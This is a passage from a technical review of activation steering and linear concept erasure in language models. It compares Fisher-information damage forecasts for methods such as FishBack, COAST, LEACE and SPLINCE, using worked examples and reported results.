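The best edit is longer than the step along q but has about a seventh of the predicted damage. Correcting the direction makes no difference when q is an eigenvector of G, as (1, 0) is here, because q and G†q point the same way.

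The last row shows the effect of regularisation. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of G is roughly 50 to 100 million times the smallest. G† divides by each eigenvalue, so the smallest ones, which are hard to estimate, can dominate the result and make the steps enormous. FishBack instead uses (G + τI)⁻¹q, with τ equal to the median positive eigenvalue of G. This loses some of the predicted saving but makes the edit shorter and more stable.

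A single step uses G and q at the starting activation, but both change as the activation moves, so FishBack takes 30 steps. On GPT-2 Small, it recomputes everything at each step. On models with 8 billion parameters, it keeps the original Jacobian and updates only H and q, because recomputing the Jacobian took about 30 times longer and gave worse results. It also keeps only the 1,000 most likely tokens and about 50 directions of G. Even so, each prompt needs the equivalent of about 280 runs through the later layers before steering starts.

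Wang and colleagues tested a direction that only partly follows the formula. To guarantee progress towards the target, they fixed its cosine with q at 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models, and used the formula only for the remaining part. On the larger models, the formula's full solution was already closer to q, with median cosines of 0.68 to 0.87, so fixing the cosine at 0.5 turned the edit further from q than that solution is.

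### What FishBack's guarantee covers

FishBack minimises the total movement of the output, but some of that movement is the intended change. Wang and colleagues prove that the same direction also minimises unintended movement if the concept is separable, the condition Park and colleagues use. Separability requires all the word pairs to have the same odds, so if "runs" is three times as likely as "run", "walks" must be three times as likely as "walk". This must be true for every activation the edit could reach, so in practice it will hold only approximately.

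Even for a separable concept, the guarantee concerns the whole content distribution, including the total probability of the word pairs. The off-target KL that Wang and colleagues report covers only the rescaled probabilities of tokens outside the pairs. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", this KL is zero for ordinary steering, even though the probability of "friend" rose by 15 percentage points.

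They argue that the tokens outside the pairs account for most of the content divergence because the paired words have little probability. But they selected prompts on which the three most likely next tokens all belonged to pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. The reported measure therefore has a weight of at most 0.3 in the quantity the theorem minimises. The measure is still reasonable, and the results are evidence about the method, but they don't directly test the theorem.

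### FishBack's experiments

Wang and colleagues used three concepts, all changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "run" to "running", and "run" to "ran". For each concept and layer, they took 50 passages of web text for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and 100 for Qwen3-8B. They steered each passage until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the two forms' combined probability, and compared methods at the same level.

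The table compares FishBack with CAA and four other methods. ActAdd takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, ITI (inference-time intervention) uses probes on attention heads, ReFT trains an edit to the activations, and Representation Surgery fits a linear map. For each method, the table gives the median ratio of its off-target KL to FishBack's, with the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower off-target KL in brackets. It covers all four GPT-2 Small layers tested and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

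| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Best of these in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |
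| Flat metric (along q) | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

Compared with each of the other methods, FishBack reduced off-target KL by a median factor of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 on the larger models. The advantage varied a lot between cases, and CAA, a much simpler method, did less off-target damage than FishBack in about 30% of them.

The flat-metric comparison is the most informative about Fisher information. The flat-metric version uses the same probe, Jacobian and step-by-step procedure as FishBack, but moves along q as if G were the identity, so FishBack's gain over it, between 1.30 and 2.45, comes from G. On GPT-2 Small this gain is smaller than the gain over any of the five rival methods, so part of FishBack's advantage there probably comes from computing a new direction for each prompt instead of adding a fixed vector.

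These ratios include only cases in which both methods reached all four concept levels. On Qwen3-8B, steering along q often failed to reach all four, and the figure of 2.45 is based on 165 of 600 cases. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13% of its targets. At layer 11 of the same model, FishBack reached 91% of targets, while the flat metric reached all of them.

FishBack's advantage almost disappeared about three quarters of the way through the layers of the larger models. Wang and colleagues compared FishBack with each alternative, including the flat metric, on each concept, and counted the comparisons in which FishBack was significantly better.

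| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 17 | 10 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

They attribute this to G becoming more even at late layers, which leaves less to gain from correcting the direction. That fits Qwen3-8B, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue fell with depth from 120,000 to 18,000 and then 2,900. It fits Llama-3-8B less well, because the ratio barely changed between the middle layer (4,000) and the late one (3,900). On GPT-2 Small, the advantage was most consistent at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

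Using the output layer's matrix H at a middle layer, without the Jacobian J, produced 1.4 to 2.7 times as much off-target KL as FishBack on GPT-2 Small and 1.4 to 3.6 times as much on Qwen3-8B. The evidence on Llama-3-8B was inconclusive. J's information about later layers therefore matters, and dual steering can't simply be applied at an earlier layer.

FishBack's experiments compare the damage from different directions, but they don't compare predicted damage with measured damage in nats. A direction can be good even if the damage forecast is inaccurate. In a small artificial model, FishBack's direction had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true minimiser, even though the steps were typically hundreds of times longer than the distance within which the theory guarantees the forecast.

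### A cost based on activations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage inside the model instead of at its output. They think of an activation as a combination of features, which are directions that each represent some concept. An edit δ changes the activation's alignment with a feature f by fᵀδ, and the average squared change over all features is δᵀE[ffᵀ]δ. Nobody can list all the features, so they replace E[ffᵀ] with the second moment of the activations,

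Σ = E[hhᵀ]

which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text after scaling each activation to length one. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length unchanged, fixes its cosine with the steering direction, and looks for the edit with the smallest δᵀΣδ.

This penalty is high in directions where activations are usually large, including the direction of the mean activation, even if activations hardly vary along it. The matrix is computed without gradients, so it doesn't capture how later layers use each direction.

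Σ is the same kind of matrix as the input factor A in K-FAC. This factor matters for weight changes but drops out of the Fisher forecast for a steering vector. Ikram and colleagues draw a related distinction in their theorem about CrispEdit, between protecting a layer's inputs and protecting the model's predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless found that higher values of their cost were strongly correlated with lower benchmark accuracy. They steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with ActAdd and COAST at many settings and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of about 100 questions each, covering science, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, pronoun resolution and school mathematics. The correlation between average cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark.

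Most of the variation in that test comes from edit strength. The ActAdd coefficient ranged from −10 to 10 and the COAST angle from 0° to 180°, with the same target concept throughout. For a fixed vector, δᵀΣδ is proportional to the square of the strength for any Σ, so the squared length of the edit would give the same correlation across the ActAdd settings. The result therefore doesn't show that Σ identifies harmful directions.

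Comparing COAST with Slerp is a better test of Σ. Slerp rotates the activation straight towards the steering direction, which is also what COAST does when Σ treats all directions equally. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the angles.

| Model | Slerp, six benchmarks | COAST, six benchmarks | Slerp, school mathematics | COAST, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.95 | 65.70 | 67.65 | 68.80 |
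| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.10 | 60.43 | 60.29 | 62.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 71.41 | 71.39 | 61.74 | 62.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.88 | 72.17 | 83.39 | 85.21 |

The averages differ by at most about 0.3 points and are nearly identical on the model with the strong correlations. School mathematics is the only benchmark on which COAST did better for all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. This may be a real benefit, but 100 questions are too few to establish that with confidence. The comparison may also understate how much using Σ can help, because COAST started from the Slerp solution and took only one optimisation step.

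### When the two costs disagree

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", and the difference between the logits is 0.1h₁ + h₂ plus a constant. Over ordinary text, h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances of 9 and 0.25. On the current prompt, "yes" has probability 0.8. If we ignore COAST's constraint on length, two edits of equal size compare as follows.

| Edit δ | Second-moment cost δᵀΣδ | Fisher forecast (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
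|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The second-moment measure is 36 times higher for (1, 0) than for (0, 1), but (0, 1) changes the prediction about 80 times as much. The activations vary widely along h₁, but the output barely depends on it.

Minimising the second-moment cost can give a worse edit than not optimising at all. If raising either coordinate strengthened the target concept equally, it would favour an edit that is 97% h₂, with a Fisher forecast of 0.076 nats, compared with 0.024 nats for an equal split.

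The second-moment ranking also depends on the units of h₁. Picozzi notes that any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations leaves every output the same if the next computation is adjusted to compensate. Suppose we divide h₁ by 10 and multiply its weight by 10. The edit (1, 0) becomes (0.1, 0) and the variance falls to 0.09, so the second-moment cost drops from 9 to 0.0009. This is now far below the cost of (0, 1), although both edits affect the output exactly as before. The Fisher forecasts stay the same because G transforms along with the coordinates.

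The geometry of activations can still carry useful information about outputs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each topic, they fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the corresponding output distributions. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.89 to 0.999, while straight-line distances between activations correlated with distances between outputs at only 0.36 to 0.89. The researchers expect the geometry of where activations lie to match the geometry of what outputs depend on for structured concepts like these.

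Their result doesn't support COAST's weighting, though. Wurgaft and colleagues steer along paths where natural activations are common. A simple version of that idea would use the inverse of Σ, which penalizes edits less along directions where activations vary widely, whereas COAST penalizes them more. In the two-coordinate example, the inverse would rank the edits in the same order as the Fisher forecast. It may not do so in general, since activations can vary little along a direction that no later layer uses.

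### From directions to named abilities

Dual steering and FishBack provide evidence that Fisher information helps find better steering directions. COAST's correlations show that a simple measure can rank different strengths of similar edits by the damage they do. None of these results predicts how much an edit will damage a specific ability.

FishBack's G describes the prompt that the user is steering, so it limits changes to other possible next words in that sentence but doesn't measure how the same vector would affect an arithmetic question. Picozzi averages G over a set of reference prompts and designs reusable edits around the average. These edits worked on new prompts and disturbed the model's behaviour on the reference prompts less than edits designed with a flat metric. If the reference prompts were all arithmetic problems, the average would be an ability-specific Fisher for arithmetic.

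COAST's study measured accuracy on six benchmarks but gave each edit a single score for all of them, which can't be used to predict whether mathematics will suffer more than common sense. Ong and colleagues aimed to rank other behaviours by how strongly a given steering vector will affect them. Forecasting damage to abilities requires the same kind of ranking, which compares abilities for a fixed edit rather than edit strengths for a fixed ability.

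## Fisher-based estimates for concept erasure

Unlike a steering vector, an eraser moves each activation by a different amount, so forecasting its damage requires averaging over activations as well as predictions. For LEACE, the best-known linear eraser, this average has a simple form. It also implies that Fisher information can forecast LEACE's damage but, in its simplest form, can't suggest a less damaging eraser.

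### How linear erasers work

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept a little at a time:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Delete the part of each activation that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

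After 35 rounds of removing gender information from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy.

Each round of INLP deletes at least one more direction, along with whatever else the model stores there. In *LEACE*, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations without fully hiding words' parts of speech, while the LEACE method hid them by removing 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting only the direction between the two gender groups' means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words.

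LEACE also targets the difference in means. For a concept with two values, let d be the difference between the groups' mean activations, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the activations. The general formula then reduces to

δ(h) = −d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The fraction, s(h), is a linear measure of the concept. The edit subtracts s(h)d from h. The mean of s(h) differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so the edit makes their mean activations equal.

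Orthogonal projection, a simpler eraser, uses dᵀ(h − μ)/(dᵀd) in place of s(h). This also makes the means equal, but it ignores the correlations between coordinates that LEACE uses to restore part of what it deletes.

### What LEACE does not remove

Two groups can have equal mean activations and still be distinguishable. For example, if one group's activations are −1 or +1 with equal probability and the other group's are always 0, both means are 0. LEACE would therefore change nothing, but we could still tell the groups apart by the absolute value of their activations.

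Even a linear rule can beat chance here. If the groups are equal in size, guessing the first group whenever the activation exceeds 0.5 is right 75% of the time. LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used to train classifiers, but not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a score for how well a classifier ranks examples.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender could be unreadable when all professions are pooled but still readable among nurses. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use any of this remaining information.

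### Deriving the forecast

Since δ = −s(h)d, the forecast for one activation is ½ s(h)² dᵀG(h)d, where G(h) is the pullback Fisher metric. Averaging over activations gives

½ E[δᵀG(h)δ] = ½ E[s(h)² dᵀG(h)d]

If G is the same for every activation, dᵀGd moves outside the average. The rest follows from the definition of Σ:

E[s²] = dᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)² = 1 / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The forecast is therefore

½ dᵀGd / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

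For example, let d = (1, 0), μ = 0, Σ = [ 1  0.5 ; 0.5  1 ] and G = diag(0.4, 0.02). Then dᵀGd = 0.4 and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 4/3, so the forecast for LEACE is 0.15 nats. LEACE replaces h₁ with 0.5h₂, its best linear prediction from h₂. Orthogonal projection sets h₁ to zero, and its forecast is 0.20 nats.

The length of d cancels out of the formula, so if Σ stays the same, erasing a concept that barely separates the groups should do as much damage as erasing one that separates them widely in the same direction. LEACE removes all the variation along d that other directions don't predict, because it can't isolate the part that comes from the concept.

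*LEACE* also derives Oracle LEACE, which avoids this by using each input's label when making the edit. With two equal groups, it moves one by −d/2 and the other by +d/2, so its forecast is ⅛ dᵀGd. That is 0.05 nats in the example, a third of the forecast for ordinary LEACE, and it does shrink as the groups get closer together.

Forecasting damage to a particular ability requires activations from prompts that use it, as well as the Fisher matrix for those prompts. Suppose that arithmetic prompts have the same G and Σ as other text, but their average h₁ is 2 instead of 0. An eraser fitted to general text would move their activations much further, and the forecast for arithmetic would be 0.95 nats instead of 0.15. The eraser could therefore do the most damage on prompts unlike the text used to fit it, even if the model is no more sensitive on those prompts.

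### Why a constant Fisher matrix cannot improve LEACE

FishBack used Fisher information to find less damaging steering directions. For erasure, choosing the eraser with the smallest E[δᵀGδ] gives the existing method LEACE.

*LEACE* proves that among all affine erasers (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that make the group means equal, the same one minimises E[δᵀMδ] for every positive semidefinite matrix M. The proof chooses axes between which M has no interactions, so E[δᵀMδ] becomes a weighted sum of one term per axis. The best edit along each axis doesn't depend on that axis's weight, so the solution is the same whatever the weights are. The paper describes M as a possible local approximation to KL divergence, and G is such an approximation.

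The paper does not discuss Fisher information, but its results imply that, under a constant Fisher matrix G, no affine eraser with the same guarantee as LEACE has a lower damage forecast over the text used to fit LEACE. Other erasers can match LEACE's forecast if G is zero in some directions. G can still forecast how much damage LEACE will do, and can help choose a layer or compare concepts.

An input-dependent G(h) could do better. Suppose half the prompts are arithmetic and half are trivia. On both kinds, h₁ and h₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation is 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.2 on trivia. The sensitivity to h₁ is 0.75 on arithmetic and 0.05 on trivia. Overall, Σ and the average G along d are the same as before.

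| Eraser | h₁ becomes | Arithmetic (nats) | Trivia (nats) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.200 |
| LEACE | 0.5h₂ | 0.169 | 0.026 | 0.098 |
| Weighted by sensitivity | 0.76h₂ | 0.136 | 0.032 | 0.084 |

All three erasers make the group means equal, because the groups differ only in h₁ and each eraser replaces h₁ with a multiple of h₂. The last one uses LEACE's formula but weights each activation by dᵀG(h)d when computing the covariance. This lowers the average forecast by 14% but raises it on trivia. A constant G can also give the wrong forecast for LEACE itself. Here it gives 0.15 nats instead of 0.098, because LEACE makes smaller edits on the prompts where the model is more sensitive.

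Someone who wanted to protect only arithmetic could also improve on LEACE by using the covariance of arithmetic activations in the formula. That improvement would come from the distribution of those activations and would not need Fisher information.

### Damage to correlated features

Erasing gender can remove information about professions, because the two are correlated in the data. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, an eraser designed to prevent this. Later papers, such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), call it SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it makes the group means equal, but it also keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged. It makes the smallest change of any eraser that does both.

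In the earlier two-coordinate example with constant G, suppose that a task label has a covariance of 0.3 with both h₁ and h₂.

| Eraser | h₁ becomes | Forecast (nats) | Covariance of edited h₁ with task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.5h₂ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| SPLINCE | h₂ | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Orthogonal projection and SPLINCE have the same damage forecast, even though orthogonal projection destroys the task information in h₁ and SPLINCE preserves all of it. The LEACE theorem implies that, under a constant G, SPLINCE can never have a lower forecast than LEACE, however well it protects the task.

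Holstege and colleagues tested the erasers on the last layer of Llama models, using sentences about professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but keep facts, such as waitresses being women. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

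| Model and score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

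SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an orthogonal projection. All three erasers removed most of the stereotype's influence, but SAL and LEACE also weakened the factual information. SPLINCE kept more of the factual information, but on the two Llama 2 models it made the factual influence over 50% stronger than in the original. Keeping a covariance fixed therefore does not guarantee that the model's predictions stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails at middle layers.

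They prove that the choice between these erasers makes no difference if one then trains a new linear classifier without regularisation, because the classifier can compensate for any difference between erasers that delete the same directions. Tests that retrain a classifier can therefore underestimate the harm to a language model whose later layers stay fixed. In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT lowered the accuracy of profession prediction from 79.3% to 77.3%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 78.1%.

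Edits to weights can also damage related knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) removed knowledge of topics such as Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. Its method, PISCES, splits the output vectors of the feed-forward layers into interpretable features and suppresses those that represent the topic. Afterwards the model kept 97.2% of its score on general knowledge (MMLU) and 84.1% of its score on similar topics. With the fact editor MEMIT, it kept 56.9% and 38%, respectively. Both methods did more damage on topics similar to the erased one, which a single average over general text would miss.

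### Does erasure always do harm?

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies LEACE to text embeddings, which are vectors for comparing documents. Embeddings often group documents by language or source instead of by subject. After the researchers erased language from one model's embeddings, the share of German and Italian court summaries whose closest match was a summary of the same case rose from 17.5% to 82.6%.

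To look for side effects, they fitted one eraser to bills and newspaper articles and another to two sources of legal summaries. They applied both erasers to two embedding models and tested the models on unrelated collections of legal and news text. Neither eraser made search or similarity scores worse. Deleting the directions in which the embeddings vary most did much more harm on the same kind of benchmark, so LEACE's choice of direction mattered.

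This evidence is encouraging but narrow. All the tests compared embeddings directly, so there were no later layers for an edit to disrupt, and an eraser for two sources removes only one direction.

The study gives another reason not to treat the size of a change as a measure of its harm. LEACE tended to help more when a single direction accounted for a larger share of the embeddings' variance (a correlation of 0.79), and that direction often represented the concept being erased. The largest edits may therefore have helped the most, but a forecast of damage that is never negative would rank them as the most damaging.

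### Quadratic erasers that backfire

If equalizing the groups' means isn't enough, an eraser could also equalize their covariances. Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived a method for this, called QLEACE, in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They trained networks to classify images edited with QLEACE and measured how hard the classes were to learn. The table shows their results on one standard image dataset, where a lower number means easier learning.

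| Network | Original images | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made learning harder for most networks but much easier for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, which leaves traces that a powerful enough network can learn to recognise. In a related experiment, networks performed poorly for about 16 rounds of training, and then their loss suddenly dropped below their loss on unedited images.

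A language model with fixed weights would not learn to use such traces, but a new classifier trained on its edited activations might. Oracle LEACE also treats each group differently, so it could carry the same risk.

The argument against using a constant Fisher matrix doesn't extend to QLEACE. Quirke and Belrose minimise ordinary squared distance, and the best way to turn one covariance into another generally depends on the distance measure. Replacing that distance with a Fisher forecast could therefore produce a quadratic eraser that does less damage, though it would not remove the traces.

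### Comparing concepts with random directions

Erasing a concept can also test whether a model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT and measured the effect on word prediction. How easily a classifier could read a property did not predict how much removing it affected word prediction. The forecast formula also separates these quantities, since readability depends on dᵀΣ⁻¹d and the group sizes, while the model's sensitivity depends on dᵀGd.

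Almost any edit does some harm, so these tests need a control. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing the concept at one layer at a time, and compared this with deleting 18 random directions. LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11, while INLP's largest effect was at layer 6. Since INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, its result may reflect the size of the edit more than the loss of part-of-speech information.

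Deleting an equal number of random directions may change the activations much less than erasing the concept does. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 17 random directions contain about 0.4% of the variance on average, but directions that separate nouns from verbs may contain much more. A better control would delete other directions for which Fisher information predicts similar damage. If erasing the concept still did more harm, the size of the change could not easily explain the difference.

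*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that LEACE is a poor measure of how much a model uses a concept. The study generated pairs of medical descriptions that differed in a symptom and its consequences, recorded how each model's diagnosis changed, and tested whether erasing the symptom with LEACE predicted those changes. LEACE ranked the effects of different symptoms correctly 46% of the time, no better than guessing, while the best method was right 75% of the time. So even a perfect forecast of the change caused by LEACE would not show how much the model relied on the concept.

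### Erasing at every layer

A model can recompute a concept after an eraser removes it, because later layers still have access to the surrounding words. *LEACE* therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The study removed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured their loss in bits per byte on about 4 million tokens.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
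|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without using the context. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, but scrubbing part of speech did severe damage. The study concludes that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information and that LEACE does less unnecessary harm than SAL.

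The comparison with SAL is convincing, but LEACE also did considerable damage. Three of the Pythia models did worse after LEACE than predictions based on frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use frequencies, so scrubbing must have disrupted other things as well.

SAL ignores correlations, but it also has no constant term to keep the mean activation in place, which may also contribute to its disadvantage. If h₁ had a mean of 2 in the original two-coordinate example, the forecast for orthogonal projection without a constant term would rise from 0.20 to 1.00 nats, while LEACE's would stay at 0.15.

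A forecast for one layer doesn't extend to scrubbing because, to second order, the effects of edits at different layers add up before squaring, just as they do for edits at different token positions. Suppose the forecast for erasing at each of 32 layers alone is 0.01 nats. The total forecast is 0.32 nats if the effects are unrelated, but 10.2 nats if they all change the prediction in the same way. It could also be close to zero if they cancel.

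Erasures at different layers also interact. Erasing at layer 5 changes the means and covariances of the activations that reach layer 6, so a layer 6 eraser fitted to the original model may no longer work. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in order, each on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. A forecast would have to estimate d, Σ and G in the same way. That would require running most of the edited model, and measuring the KL divergence directly would then take little extra work.

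In early experiments, scrubbing with LEACE made activations at some layers grow until the calculation failed. LEACE can enlarge some activations while restoring correlated information, but an orthogonal projection never enlarges them. The study fixed this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The mixture still equalizes the group means but is no longer the smallest possible edit that does so.

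The measured damage is also far too large for a second-order approximation. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte, or roughly 3 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. An eraser's edit also can't be scaled down, because the erasure guarantee requires removing the whole difference between the means.

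## How edit strength limits the quadratic forecast

Anyone who uses a steering vector has to choose its strength, α, whereas an eraser's edit has a fixed size. According to the quadratic forecast, doubling α quadruples the damage. Picozzi found that the forecast closely matched measured KL divergence, but only tested small edits. For stronger edits, damage can grow much faster than forecast, then level off while the forecast keeps rising.

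### Activation plateaus

When researchers gradually change an activation at an early layer, the later layers often respond weakly at first, then change abruptly. The region of weak response around a normal activation is called an activation plateau.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured plateaus in GPT-2 Small. They moved the activation of the last token in a ten-token passage along a straight line, in 100 steps of length 0.5. A typical activation there has a length of about 56. After each step, they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved from its original position.

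They moved 1,000 activations towards real activations from other passages, and 1,000 towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The table shows how far the early activation had moved, on average, when the response changed.

| Change in the final layer's response | Towards real activations | Towards random points |
|---|---|---|
| Slope differs from its initial value by over 10% | 12.1 | 14.9 |
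| Slope is steepest | 20.6 | 26.2 |

Even on the plateau, the final activation moved roughly in proportion to the edit. The quadratic forecast assumes this proportionality, with the Jacobian J giving the rate of movement, and becomes unreliable when that rate changes. For edits towards real activations, the rate changed after about a fifth of a typical activation's length. Since steering vectors are built from real activations, they may leave the plateau sooner than random noise would.

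The distance to the target also affects where the response is steepest. To allow for this, Giglemiani and colleagues mixed the original and target activations, varying the target's share from 0% to 100%. The response was steepest at a share of 52% on average for real targets and 65% for random ones. For real targets, the steepest point was mostly between 30% and 70%. The researchers suggest that the later layers process the mixture like the original activation below 30% and like the target above 70%.

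In another test, they started from different kinds of activation and recorded when the final activation had moved by 20. Real activations had wider plateaus than random points or artificial activations built from a sparse autoencoder's features. An already edited activation might therefore be less resistant to a second edit, but they did not test this.

### How KL divergence can imitate a plateau

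Giglemiani and colleagues measured distances between activations because plots of KL divergence can be misleading. KL divergence rose in a step-like curve even when they moved the final activation, just before the logits, in a straight line, with no later layers to resist the change.

The softmax function can produce this shape by itself. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 99% and an edit steadily lowers its logit relative to "no".

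| Fall in the logit gap | Probability of "yes" | Forecast (nats) | Exact KL (nats) | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.005 | 0.007 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 93% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 64% | 0.079 | 0.39 | 4.9 times |
| 8 | 3% | 0.32 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |

As edit strength increases, KL divergence barely rises at first and then rises steeply, even though the logits change at a constant rate. For very large changes, KL divergence grows in proportion to the change in the logits instead of its square, so the quadratic forecast eventually becomes too high.

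### Plateaus in different directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether plateaus are narrower in directions that represent concepts. They rotated activations instead of adding a vector, to keep their length fixed. For a unit vector d perpendicular to the activation h, a rotation by angle θ gives

h' = h cos θ + ‖h‖ d sin θ

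The Gemma-2-9B study edited layer 2 and measured how far activations moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short passages. For each pair of directions, it found the largest movement each direction produced alone and set the plateau's edge at half the smaller of the two values. The study had first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some never reached it and others passed it almost immediately. The plateau's edge therefore does not mark a fixed amount of damage, and its position can't be compared between this study and the GPT-2 one.

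They then rotated activations towards mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of each direction at the edge, and x₁ and y₁ the amounts needed when using each direction alone. They fitted the curve

(x/x₁)ⁿ + (y/y₁)ⁿ = 1

If the response is a quadratic form without interactions between the two directions, the curve is an ellipse and n = 2. If n is above 2, a mixture of the two directions has to be larger to reach the edge than it would at n = 2.

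| Type of direction | Median n |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts, as in CAA | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised to change later layers | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 |

The value of n stayed above 2 for contrasting prompts in six models, with added vectors as well as rotations, and with KL divergence as the measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this as evidence that models correct errors by suppressing small random disturbances while remaining sensitive to the directions they use for concepts. They note that the plateaus could also occur because later layers pull unusual activations back towards normal ones.

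An interaction term in a quadratic form could also raise n. With x/x₁ and y/y₁ as the coordinates, an interaction of about −0.09 would give n = 2.3. But an interaction of +0.09 would give about 1.8, so interactions could explain the result only if most of them were negative.

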